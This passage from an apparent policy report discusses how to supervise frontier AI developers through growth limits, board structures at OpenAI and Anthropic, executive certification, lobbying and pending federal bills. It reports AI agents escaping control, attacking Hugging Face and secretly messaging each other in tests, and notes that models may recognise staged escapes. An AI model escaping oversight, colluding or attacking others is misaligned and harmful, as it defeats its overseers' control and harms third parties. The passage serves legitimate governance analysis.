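These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and most are also compatible with no effect. They are not compatible with a large increase in shutdowns or enforcement actions. The transferred plants also ran for more of the year, which gave more time for something to go wrong. Per unit of electricity generated, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 28% and enforcement actions by 42%, and both declines were statistically significant.

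Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. Taylor and Wolak give a typical market price of $50 or more per megawatt-hour, against running costs of about $15. At those figures, an owner loses about $840,000 each day a 1,000-megawatt reactor is idle. Under the old system, owners could often pass the cost of an interruption on to customers.

The incentive doesn't always favour safety. In the summer of 2011 the price in Texas briefly reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price the same reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour, and Taylor and Wolak worry that an owner might then keep running a plant that it ought to shut. Companies under price control could feel pressure too. *Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure* (Callan, 1997) cites an official 1996 assessment of the Maine Yankee plant, which identified economic pressure to produce cheap power as a root cause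 of the plant's deficiencies.

Hausman doesn't treat the result as a case for weaker rules. In a later article, she argues that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant, and might not hold for plants that are about to close permanently. She also stresses that small incidents are only an indirect guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

The developer in the running example earns revenue sooner by skipping two months of tests, and nothing stops it from selling the model afterwards. The developer's position would be closer to a reactor owner's if a serious failure of control automatically interrupted its business.

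### Conditional growth for AI developers

A supervisor could make an AI developer's expansion depend on demonstrated safety. Anthropic's original if-then commitments had this form, but the company wrote the conditions and decided whether it had met them. Under public supervision, an outside authority would do both.

Suppose the example developer expects new data centres to add $4 billion to its profit, spread evenly over the next year. If the supervisor discovers the skipped tests, it bars the company from using the new computing power until the company has fixed its release process and outsiders have checked the fixes.

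| Time needed for repairs | Profit lost | Detection probability above which skipping the tests doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $667 million | 75% |
| 3 months | $1 billion | 50% |
| 6 months | $2 billion | 25% |
| 12 months | $4 billion | 12.5% |

The highest European fine deters the same breach only if the chance of paying it is above 56%. A long limit on growth is therefore a much stronger deterrent, but the limit deters a company less than the fine does if the company can fix everything in two months. To deter such a company, the supervisor would need to set a minimum period for the limit or add a fine.

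The limit could apply to three things:

- **Computing power** is the easiest to check, because data centres are large and meters record their electricity. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Safety monitoring also uses computing power, so the supervisor should leave it out of the total, or the limit would discourage it.
- **Wider use** could mean new customers, or access to sensitive places such as hospitals and power grids. This limit would not touch models that the company uses only for its own research.
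- **Autonomy** means how long AI agents may work without a person's approval, how many may work together and what they can reach. It is closest to the danger that appeared in July 2026, but only someone with access to the company's internal records could check it.

The nuclear commission's steps suggest how to combine them. The scheme below is only an illustration.

| What the supervisor finds | Inspection | Effect on the company |
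|---|---|---|
| Planned tests complete, monitoring works | Routine | It expands as it likes |
| An agent escapes, and the company stops it quickly | Extra inspection of that failure | Similar agents need a person's approval more often |
| Tests are missing, or similar escapes recur | Inspectors stay at the company | No additional computing power or sensitive uses |
| The company loses control of agents and doesn't notice | Full review by outsiders | It suspends the agents and related training until the review is complete |

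OpenAI would have reached the last row in July 2026, because it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. It paused some training but decided for itself when to resume.

A limit on growth wouldn't be enough if the existing model were already dangerous. Wells Fargo went on mistreating customers at its old size, and a developer barred from expanding can still run thousands of agents, so the last step has to stop those agents. A limit on one company also gives its rivals a chance to take its customers. This makes it a strong deterrent, but it could do harm if the rivals were less careful and the supervisor had no power over them.

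### What AI supervision lacks

Bank supervisors can measure capital, and nuclear inspectors can count shutdowns. Even with decades of data, the supervisors missed Silicon Valley Bank's losses and the inspectors missed the hole at Davis-Besse. Measures of AI risk are much weaker. A supervisor could count escapes per million hours of agents' work, but nobody knows how well that rate would predict a catastrophe. A developer that monitored its agents closely would also record more escapes than one that didn't, so OpenAI's 80 losses of control might reflect poor control, thorough recording or both.

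It would be better to judge how each escape was discovered and how long it lasted. A company that finds and stops nine escapes out of ten within minutes is probably safer than one that reports a single escape because a stranger complained. Inspectors could stage escapes without warning and time the company's response, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. They would learn little about a model that can recognise a staged escape, so a good score should allow a company to expand only in small steps, with a new check before each.

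Nuclear plants are also easier to inspect than AI companies. There are a limited number of them, on fixed sites and with a few known designs, whereas an AI company may change its models many times between inspections held every two years. Supervisors would have to stay at the company or follow its records continuously, and doing so for years risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Taylor and Wolak found substantial evidence of this at Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company whose officials had found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives. Rotating inspectors among developers would help, though each inspector would need time to learn a new company's systems.

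AI developers also have less stake in one another's safety than banks or reactor owners do. Banks pay for failed rivals through deposit insurance, and reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, but no comparable arrangement makes one AI developer pay for another's accident. AI developers do share a reputation, but Trout expects each to leave the others to pay for protecting it. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

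Competition makes cooperation harder. When INPO began, most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could lend each other engineers with little risk of losing customers. An engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI would see valuable secrets, and competition law might forbid some of the exchange. The threat that united the nuclear companies may also weaken as more businesses come to depend on AI. Governments could then find it as hard to close the leading developers as to close the largest banks, and might rescue a developer after an accident. Trout points out that a rescue and a public backlash are to some extent alternatives, so developers who expect a rescue have less reason to fear a backlash.

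The oil industry also lacked the nuclear companies' unity, but the national commission that studied its 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico still recommended a safety institute like INPO. The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry and also wrote its technical standards. One industry representative said those standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute anyway. The commission had noted that the government could make companies join an independent institute as a condition of drilling on the publicly owned seabed. A government could attach the same condition to the government contracts and data-centre permits that AI developers want.

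## Inside the company: charters, boards and personal responsibility

Company law, like INPO's private meetings, can make individuals answer for safety. It determines whom directors serve, who appoints them and what they stand to lose if they ignore a danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual structures meant to prevent safety decisions from being based on profit.

### Whom directors serve

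Delaware law governs the boards of both companies, as it does those of most large American companies. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They may look after employees, customers or neighbours only if shareholders benefit in the end. They still have a lot of freedom, because judges rarely overrule an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. The example developer's board could give up $500 million to finish its tests, on the grounds that an accident might ruin the company, but company law does not oblige it to wait.

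Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider other people as well as shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, explains that its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each of the three should get. Directors would therefore wait if they counted the $1 billion of expected harm in full, but release early if they counted a third of it.

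Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance. The neighbours who would bear the cost of the $100 billion accident have no right to sue under this law. Shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, 2% of the company would have been worth about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected. A holder of about 22,500 shares can now bring a case. But judges will uphold any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made. A shareholder who thinks the company spends too much on safety can sue on the same terms.

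### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company to raise money, but limited investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI later proposed to remove the nonprofit from control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to reconsider, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge while dropping the limit on investors' returns.

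Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). Microsoft received 27% (Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025)), and employees and other investors hold the rest. By the end of 2025 the foundation's shares and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)).

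The foundation therefore also profits when the company grows. If the example developer had the same owners, its foundation would receive about $130 million of the $500 million from an early release.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for his not opposing the change:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it keeps a special class of shares.
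- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board must approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director serve on the foundation's board but not the company's.
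- The company publishes a report each year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a loss of its power to appoint directors.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

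These commitments have different legal force:

| Commitment | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's power to appoint directors, in the company's charter | The company and its shareholders | The foundation can ask a court to cancel an appointment it didn't make |
| The rule that only the mission counts on safety, also in the charter | The company's directors | The foundation can sue as a shareholder, or replace the directors |
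| The safety committee's right of approval, in a contract between foundation and company | The company | The foundation can ask a court to enforce the contract |
| Notice, meetings and the other terms of the memorandum | The foundation, which has to make the company comply | California's attorney general can go to the San Francisco Superior Court |

The foundation would have to enforce the first three, but nearly the same people run the foundation and the company. The attorneys general can step in if the foundation's directors neglect their duties to the charity. California's memorandum includes no fines, so the most likely remedy is a court order, which OpenAI could be punished for disobeying. The caption of California's November 2026 complaint against the foundation and the company cites other laws, not this agreement.

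The rule on safety decisions is stronger than an ordinary benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. The example developer's directors would have to ignore the $500 million and consider only whether two more months of testing would be good for humanity. But they could still argue, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause, that a careful company must keep up with careless ones.

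### The first year of foundation control

The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of OpenAI's compliance and counts it in the company's favour. Neither Kolter nor OpenAI has said publicly which models the committee delayed or why.

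The campaign is more worried about what the committee can find out. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. There were four members at the time of the restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as safety and security.

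The committee's power to halt a release is of little use against a danger that arises during testing if nobody tells the committee about it. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this matters. *Not For Private Gain* reports that OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by its agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed cyber tests three days later. Nobody has disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack.

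*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The researcher Paul Christiano became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing one. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The two delays are evidence against his claim, though they don't show that the committee would accept a large loss.

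OpenAI's 2026 financing isn't known to have changed this structure. According to the campaign, as of September the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring. It was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum lets the foundation give up its controlling shares if its own board agrees. The attorney general would then have 21 days to object in court, but the memorandum gives him no veto.

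### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a group of outsiders, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a single special share that lets the trust elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees cannot have a financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*).

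Four of the five trustee positions were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

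The trust has several limits:

- It has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can stop some company decisions, but its main power is to replace directors, which takes time.
- It can lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, so the board was split three to three between the trust's directors and the others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.
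- Others may be able to overrule it. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees do so together.
- The trust agreement is not public, and no state official negotiated it. Outsiders can't check exactly what would remove the trustees' power.

The November 2026 listing did not change the trust's four board seats but gave the founders more voting power. Ordinary and preferred shareholders used to elect the other three directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds a share with 50.1% of the general vote, which decides those three seats. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares normally have no vote.

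Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq also exempts Anthropic from some of its independence rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both members of the board's committee on safety and risk are directors whom the trust appointed.

This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, but the company still has to meet its spending commitments. Zinner reports that it has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The company raised enough to cover that year, but it will need a great deal of revenue to pay for the rest. Even directors who don't care about the share price could therefore feel pressure to release a model on time.

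### The duty to watch critical risks

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty to oversee their company's most serious risks, whatever its structure. Since the 1996 *Caremark* ruling, shareholders have been able to sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or who ignore its warnings. Almost all such suits failed for the first two decades.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* made the duty more serious. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019 because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government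 food rules. The court replied that complying with those rules didn't show the board itself had tried to monitor the company's most critical risk.

Boeing's shareholders used this precedent after the two 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 a Delaware judge let their main claims proceed, based on allegations that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families, because shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and appoint an ombudsman for employees, but a panel on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX failed two years later.

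The directors paid nothing themselves, so the personal financial threat was small. The suits probably had more effect by showing other boards what to put on their agendas. An AI developer's board that never asked for test results would now be taking an obvious legal risk. But a board that received the results, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably not be liable, because the duty is to monitor, not to make good decisions.

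Directors face a greater risk of liability if they knowingly let the company break the law. Delaware judges treat this as disloyalty even when breaking the law is profitable. Suppose the example developer's board reads that skipping the tests would violate SB 53, notes that the penalty is $1 million and the gain $500 million, and votes to skip them anyway. The low fine would not excuse the directors' decision. Safety statutes with weak penalties can therefore influence boards, provided the duty is clear enough for directors to know when the company would be breaching it.

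Shareholders will rarely sue over a breach that made them money, though, and they can recover only what the company lost. They also need evidence, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the records they can usually demand, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers. A suit is therefore likely only after an accident, and only if the board left written evidence.

### Managers who must sign

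Some laws make a named manager responsible. After the collapse of Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and finance chief of every listed American company to certify its accounts. A manager who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement similarly required Mark Zuckerberg to certify the company's compliance.

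Accounts seem to have become more reliable after 2002, but the act changed many things at once and applied to nearly all listed companies, so there are few unaffected companies to compare them with. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the act managers manipulated their accounts less but more often changed the business itself to improve the figures, for example by cutting research or offering discounts before the end of a quarter. A manager at an AI company who must certify that tests took place might likewise choose easier tests and run them all.

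Convictions have been rare. Richard Scrushy, of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged with false certification. He said his finance chiefs had deceived him, and he was acquitted in 2005, although several of them had pleaded guilty and some testified against him.

Britain tried to make that defence harder to use. Since 2016 its Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give each important responsibility to a named person, whom regulators must approve in advance. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, regulators can punish them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, though they may have been telling their regulator what it hoped to hear.

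The regulators fined only a handful of senior managers in the regime's first seven years. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB had already paid a £48.65 million fine over the same migration.

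American prosecutors have a similar record. Brandon Garrett examined 306 settlements that companies made with federal prosecutors between 2001 and 2014 to avoid a conviction. He found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases, and that few of those charged were top executives. One exception is Don Blankenship, who ran Massey Energy when an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. He spent a year in prison for conspiring to violate mine safety rules.

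Certification could work better for AI tests than for broad claims about safety. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a manager didn't believe a model was safe enough, because that is an opinion, but whether the company ran every planned test for the full two months is a question of fact. If the example developer's head of testing had to certify before release that it did, that person would have a strong reason to refuse if the tests had been cut short, and a false signature would be much easier to prove than a 1% risk.

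### Pay that the company can take back

A manager may leave with a bonus long before a hidden risk turns into an accident. Britain therefore required banks to defer part of senior managers' bonuses for up to seven years, and let banks reclaim bonuses for even longer. Regulators have since shortened the deferral period. Since December 2023, American listed companies have had to reclaim bonuses that executives received because of misstated accounts, even if the executives weren't at fault. That rule now applies to Anthropic, but it doesn't cover missed safety tests.

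Boards can reclaim more if they choose. Wells Fargo cancelled or took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division that opened the unauthorised accounts. It did so only after the scandal became public and Stumpf had faced angry questions in Congress.

What triggers the repayment matters more than the delay. Suppose a manager earns an extra $5 million for releasing the example developer's model on time, and has $20 million of deferred pay at stake:

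| When the manager loses the deferred pay | Chance | Expected loss | Average gain from skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the extra accident happens | 1% | $200,000 | $4.8 million |
| If anyone discovers the missing tests | 50% | $10 million | −$5 million |

Repayment after a catastrophe is therefore a weak deterrent, even if the sum is large. Repayment tied to the breach itself works, but only if someone finds the breach and the board is willing to act on it.

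Founders are harder to influence through bonuses. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth some $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so losing a bonus would hardly matter to them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces what they could gain personally, but the pledge does not depend on the company's safety record.

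### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's old structure gave the nonprofit's board complete legal control of the company, and its directors had no duty to maximise profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no details.

Microsoft, which had promised to invest about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days the board had agreed to Altman's return, and most of the directors who dismissed him lost their seats.

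Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety first. A law firm reviewing the events for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, but had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had misinformed the board several times about the company's safety processes. The directors might also have kept more support if they had explained their decision.

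Still, the episode is strong evidence against relying on internal structure alone. The directors had every formal power they needed, and they lost because employees and investors could take the business elsewhere. If the example developer's board delayed a model, its engineers could threaten to join a rival that would release one. A public rule that also bound the rival would make that threat much weaker. OpenAI's present structure adds a state agreement, so a board that resisted its own company could at least ask an attorney general for help.

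### What insiders see first

Committed insiders can notice a danger long before any regulator, and a safety-minded board can stop a release the same day. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, though it didn't understand what this meant. Kolter's committee delayed two models without waiting for a statute, a complaint or an accident. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, although no law required it. An outside inspector would have needed weeks to learn what these people already knew.

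Supporters of internal control can also argue that rules lead companies to do only the required minimum, while people who believe in a mission may do more. This is plausible for the founders of both companies, who were warning about AI risk before they had anything to sell. But outsiders can't verify what people believe, and the believers may leave. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack.

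Insiders' knowledge is most useful when someone outside can act on it. At Boeing, the 2012 simulator warning apparently never reached the regulator. A law could require OpenAI to give its safety committee its own staff and to tell it of every escape within a day. The law could also require the committee to tell the attorney general whenever the company overruled or bypassed it. The same duty could apply to the directors whom Anthropic's trust appoints. Employees could then take their doubts to a director legally required to pass them on, as well as to the whistleblower channels California already protects.

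## Whether the rules survive lobbying, competition and relocation

Safety duties last only while a legislature keeps them and an agency enforces them, and companies can lobby both. If the developer in the example releases two models a year, a rule requiring it to finish its tests costs it $1 billion a year. It can afford to spend a good deal to get that rule repealed, weakened or ignored.

### Stigler's theory of capture

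The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He attributed this to the time and money it takes to organise. The $1 billion of expected harm in the example comes to about $3 for each of some 340 million Americans. Hardly anyone will study a bill or telephone a senator over $3, while the developer has $500 million at stake and lawyers on its staff.

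Stigler's evidence came mainly from rules that limit competition, which an industry may want. For instance, the American airline regulator had not let any new company into the main long-distance market since 1938. Safety rules that cost an industry money fit the theory less well. In 1970, Congress passed strict laws on air pollution and workplace safety over the objections of industries much larger than AI. The political scientist James Q. Wilson suggested in 1980 that such laws pass when a scandal or disaster gives a politician a cause to champion. Public attention then fades but the industry keeps lobbying, so on this account regulatory capture is most likely in the years after a law has passed.

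An industry should also resist less when a rule binds every rival, which helps explain why AI developers sometimes ask for rules.

### The regulator that collected oil money

From 1982 the US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and inspected their platforms for safety. In 2008 it took in about $23 billion from oil, gas and other minerals. In the Gulf of Mexico it had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities.

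On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The national commission that investigated found that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety. In 1991 the federal offshore regulator had proposed requiring operators to run safety management systems, but the industry resisted, and the systems stayed voluntary until after the disaster.

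Some of the agency's staff were too close to the industry. The government's inspector general reported in May 2010 that employees in Louisiana had accepted meals, hunting trips and football tickets from oil companies. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public policy, thinks industry capture explains less of the agency's behavior than it seems to. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties wanted more drilling and more revenue, so the agency was largely doing what elected politicians asked of it. It also lacked engineers who understood deep-water wells. If he is right, a ban on gifts would not have helped much, and the agency instead needed a separate budget, more expertise and a mandate that didn't include raising money.

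The government did separate the two tasks. By October 2011 it had split the agency into three bodies, for revenue, leasing and safety, and it made safety management systems compulsory. The later record is mixed:

- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.
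- New rules on controlling wells took effect in 2016, and the next administration loosened them in 2019.
- Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. It left in place a limit of $75 million on an operator's liability for most spill damage, which officials later raised only for inflation. In 2012 former members of the commission gave Congress a D for its response.

American AI policy has a similar conflict of roles. CAISI, the federal body that tests models, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The department doesn't collect a share of AI revenue, so the conflict is milder than it was in offshore drilling.

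### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was much stricter than the one now in force.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | The developer had to be able to switch the model off completely | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Optional |
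| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days in most cases |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

If the example developer had spent $1 billion on computing to train its model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. That is a hundred times SB 53's maximum but only a fifth of the gain from early release. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models would have mattered more, because a court could have enforced it with an order.

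California legislators began narrowing SB 1047 before it was vetoed. In July 2024 Anthropic asked them to remove most enforcement before harm occurs and to drop plans for a new agency. They adopted much of what it asked for, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

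Legislators also cut back SB 53. According to CSIS, they added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Lobbying probably wasn't the only cause. The expert report Newsom commissioned after his veto mainly emphasized transparency. Academics and developers of open models had also feared being liable for how others used their work. But the result is close to what Stigler would predict. CSIS finds that across the American states, the most burdensome proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored the industry's existing practice became law.

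### Public support and private money

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed several times. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In June, *TIME* reported that the company had been lobbying European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the White House for relief from state laws in 2025. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53.

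A company can sincerely favour one rule and oppose another, and events in July 2026 gave OpenAI good reason to reconsider its position. Its views on penalties reveal more than its general statements, because a duty without a serious penalty costs a company little. Its August request to California did not seek to change the $1 million maximum penalty.

Company leaders have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who a year later joined Altman in calling for limits on AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20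 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

The $125 million is a quarter of what the example developer gains from a single early release, so spending on this scale could easily pay for itself. But it seems to have achieved little. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and the pro-safety groups did well, although AI decided few races. Stigler assumes the public has no one to pay for its campaigns, but in this case it had a few rich donors and one of the regulated companies on its side. That was unusually lucky, and safety rules can't rely on it happening again.

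### Five federal proposals

The industry would gain most from pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, and a lasting override needs an act of Congress.

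In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and barred states from regulating the development of models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes objections to the draft from industry, civil society and labour.

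The same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). It aims to displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In September Stan described an unpublished Senate draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. In November three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act, which Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

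| Proposal | Who enforces it | Sanction | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Justice Department, against states | Lawsuits and lost funding for states, nothing for developers | Challenges them in court |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | State attorneys general, among others | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on developing models for three years |
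| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in; Commerce Secretary for emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal government, with its powers still under negotiation | Power to block a release, which the company could challenge in court | Overrides them |
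| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | Federal government, agency not named in the announcement | Civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models | Keeps stronger ones |

None of these bills has passed, and any still not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the senators leading the talks, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were at a standstill by late September. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a bill will still need the president's signature. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes.

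### What the FRONTIER Act would gain and lose

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these proposals, and in several ways it is stricter than the state laws it would replace. It would treat any theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, as well as any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the July attack. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 sets none. The largest developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records.

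The strongest part is the emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, sale or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Further suspensions, of 90 days at a time, would require a full written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

The example developer earns about $8.3 million a day by releasing early, so a penalty of $1 million a day won't stop it unless prosecutors can prove at least nine simultaneous violations. The penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would exceed the gain, and the breach would be obvious. But the Secretary would first have to issue the order, and might not regard missing tests as an imminent danger.

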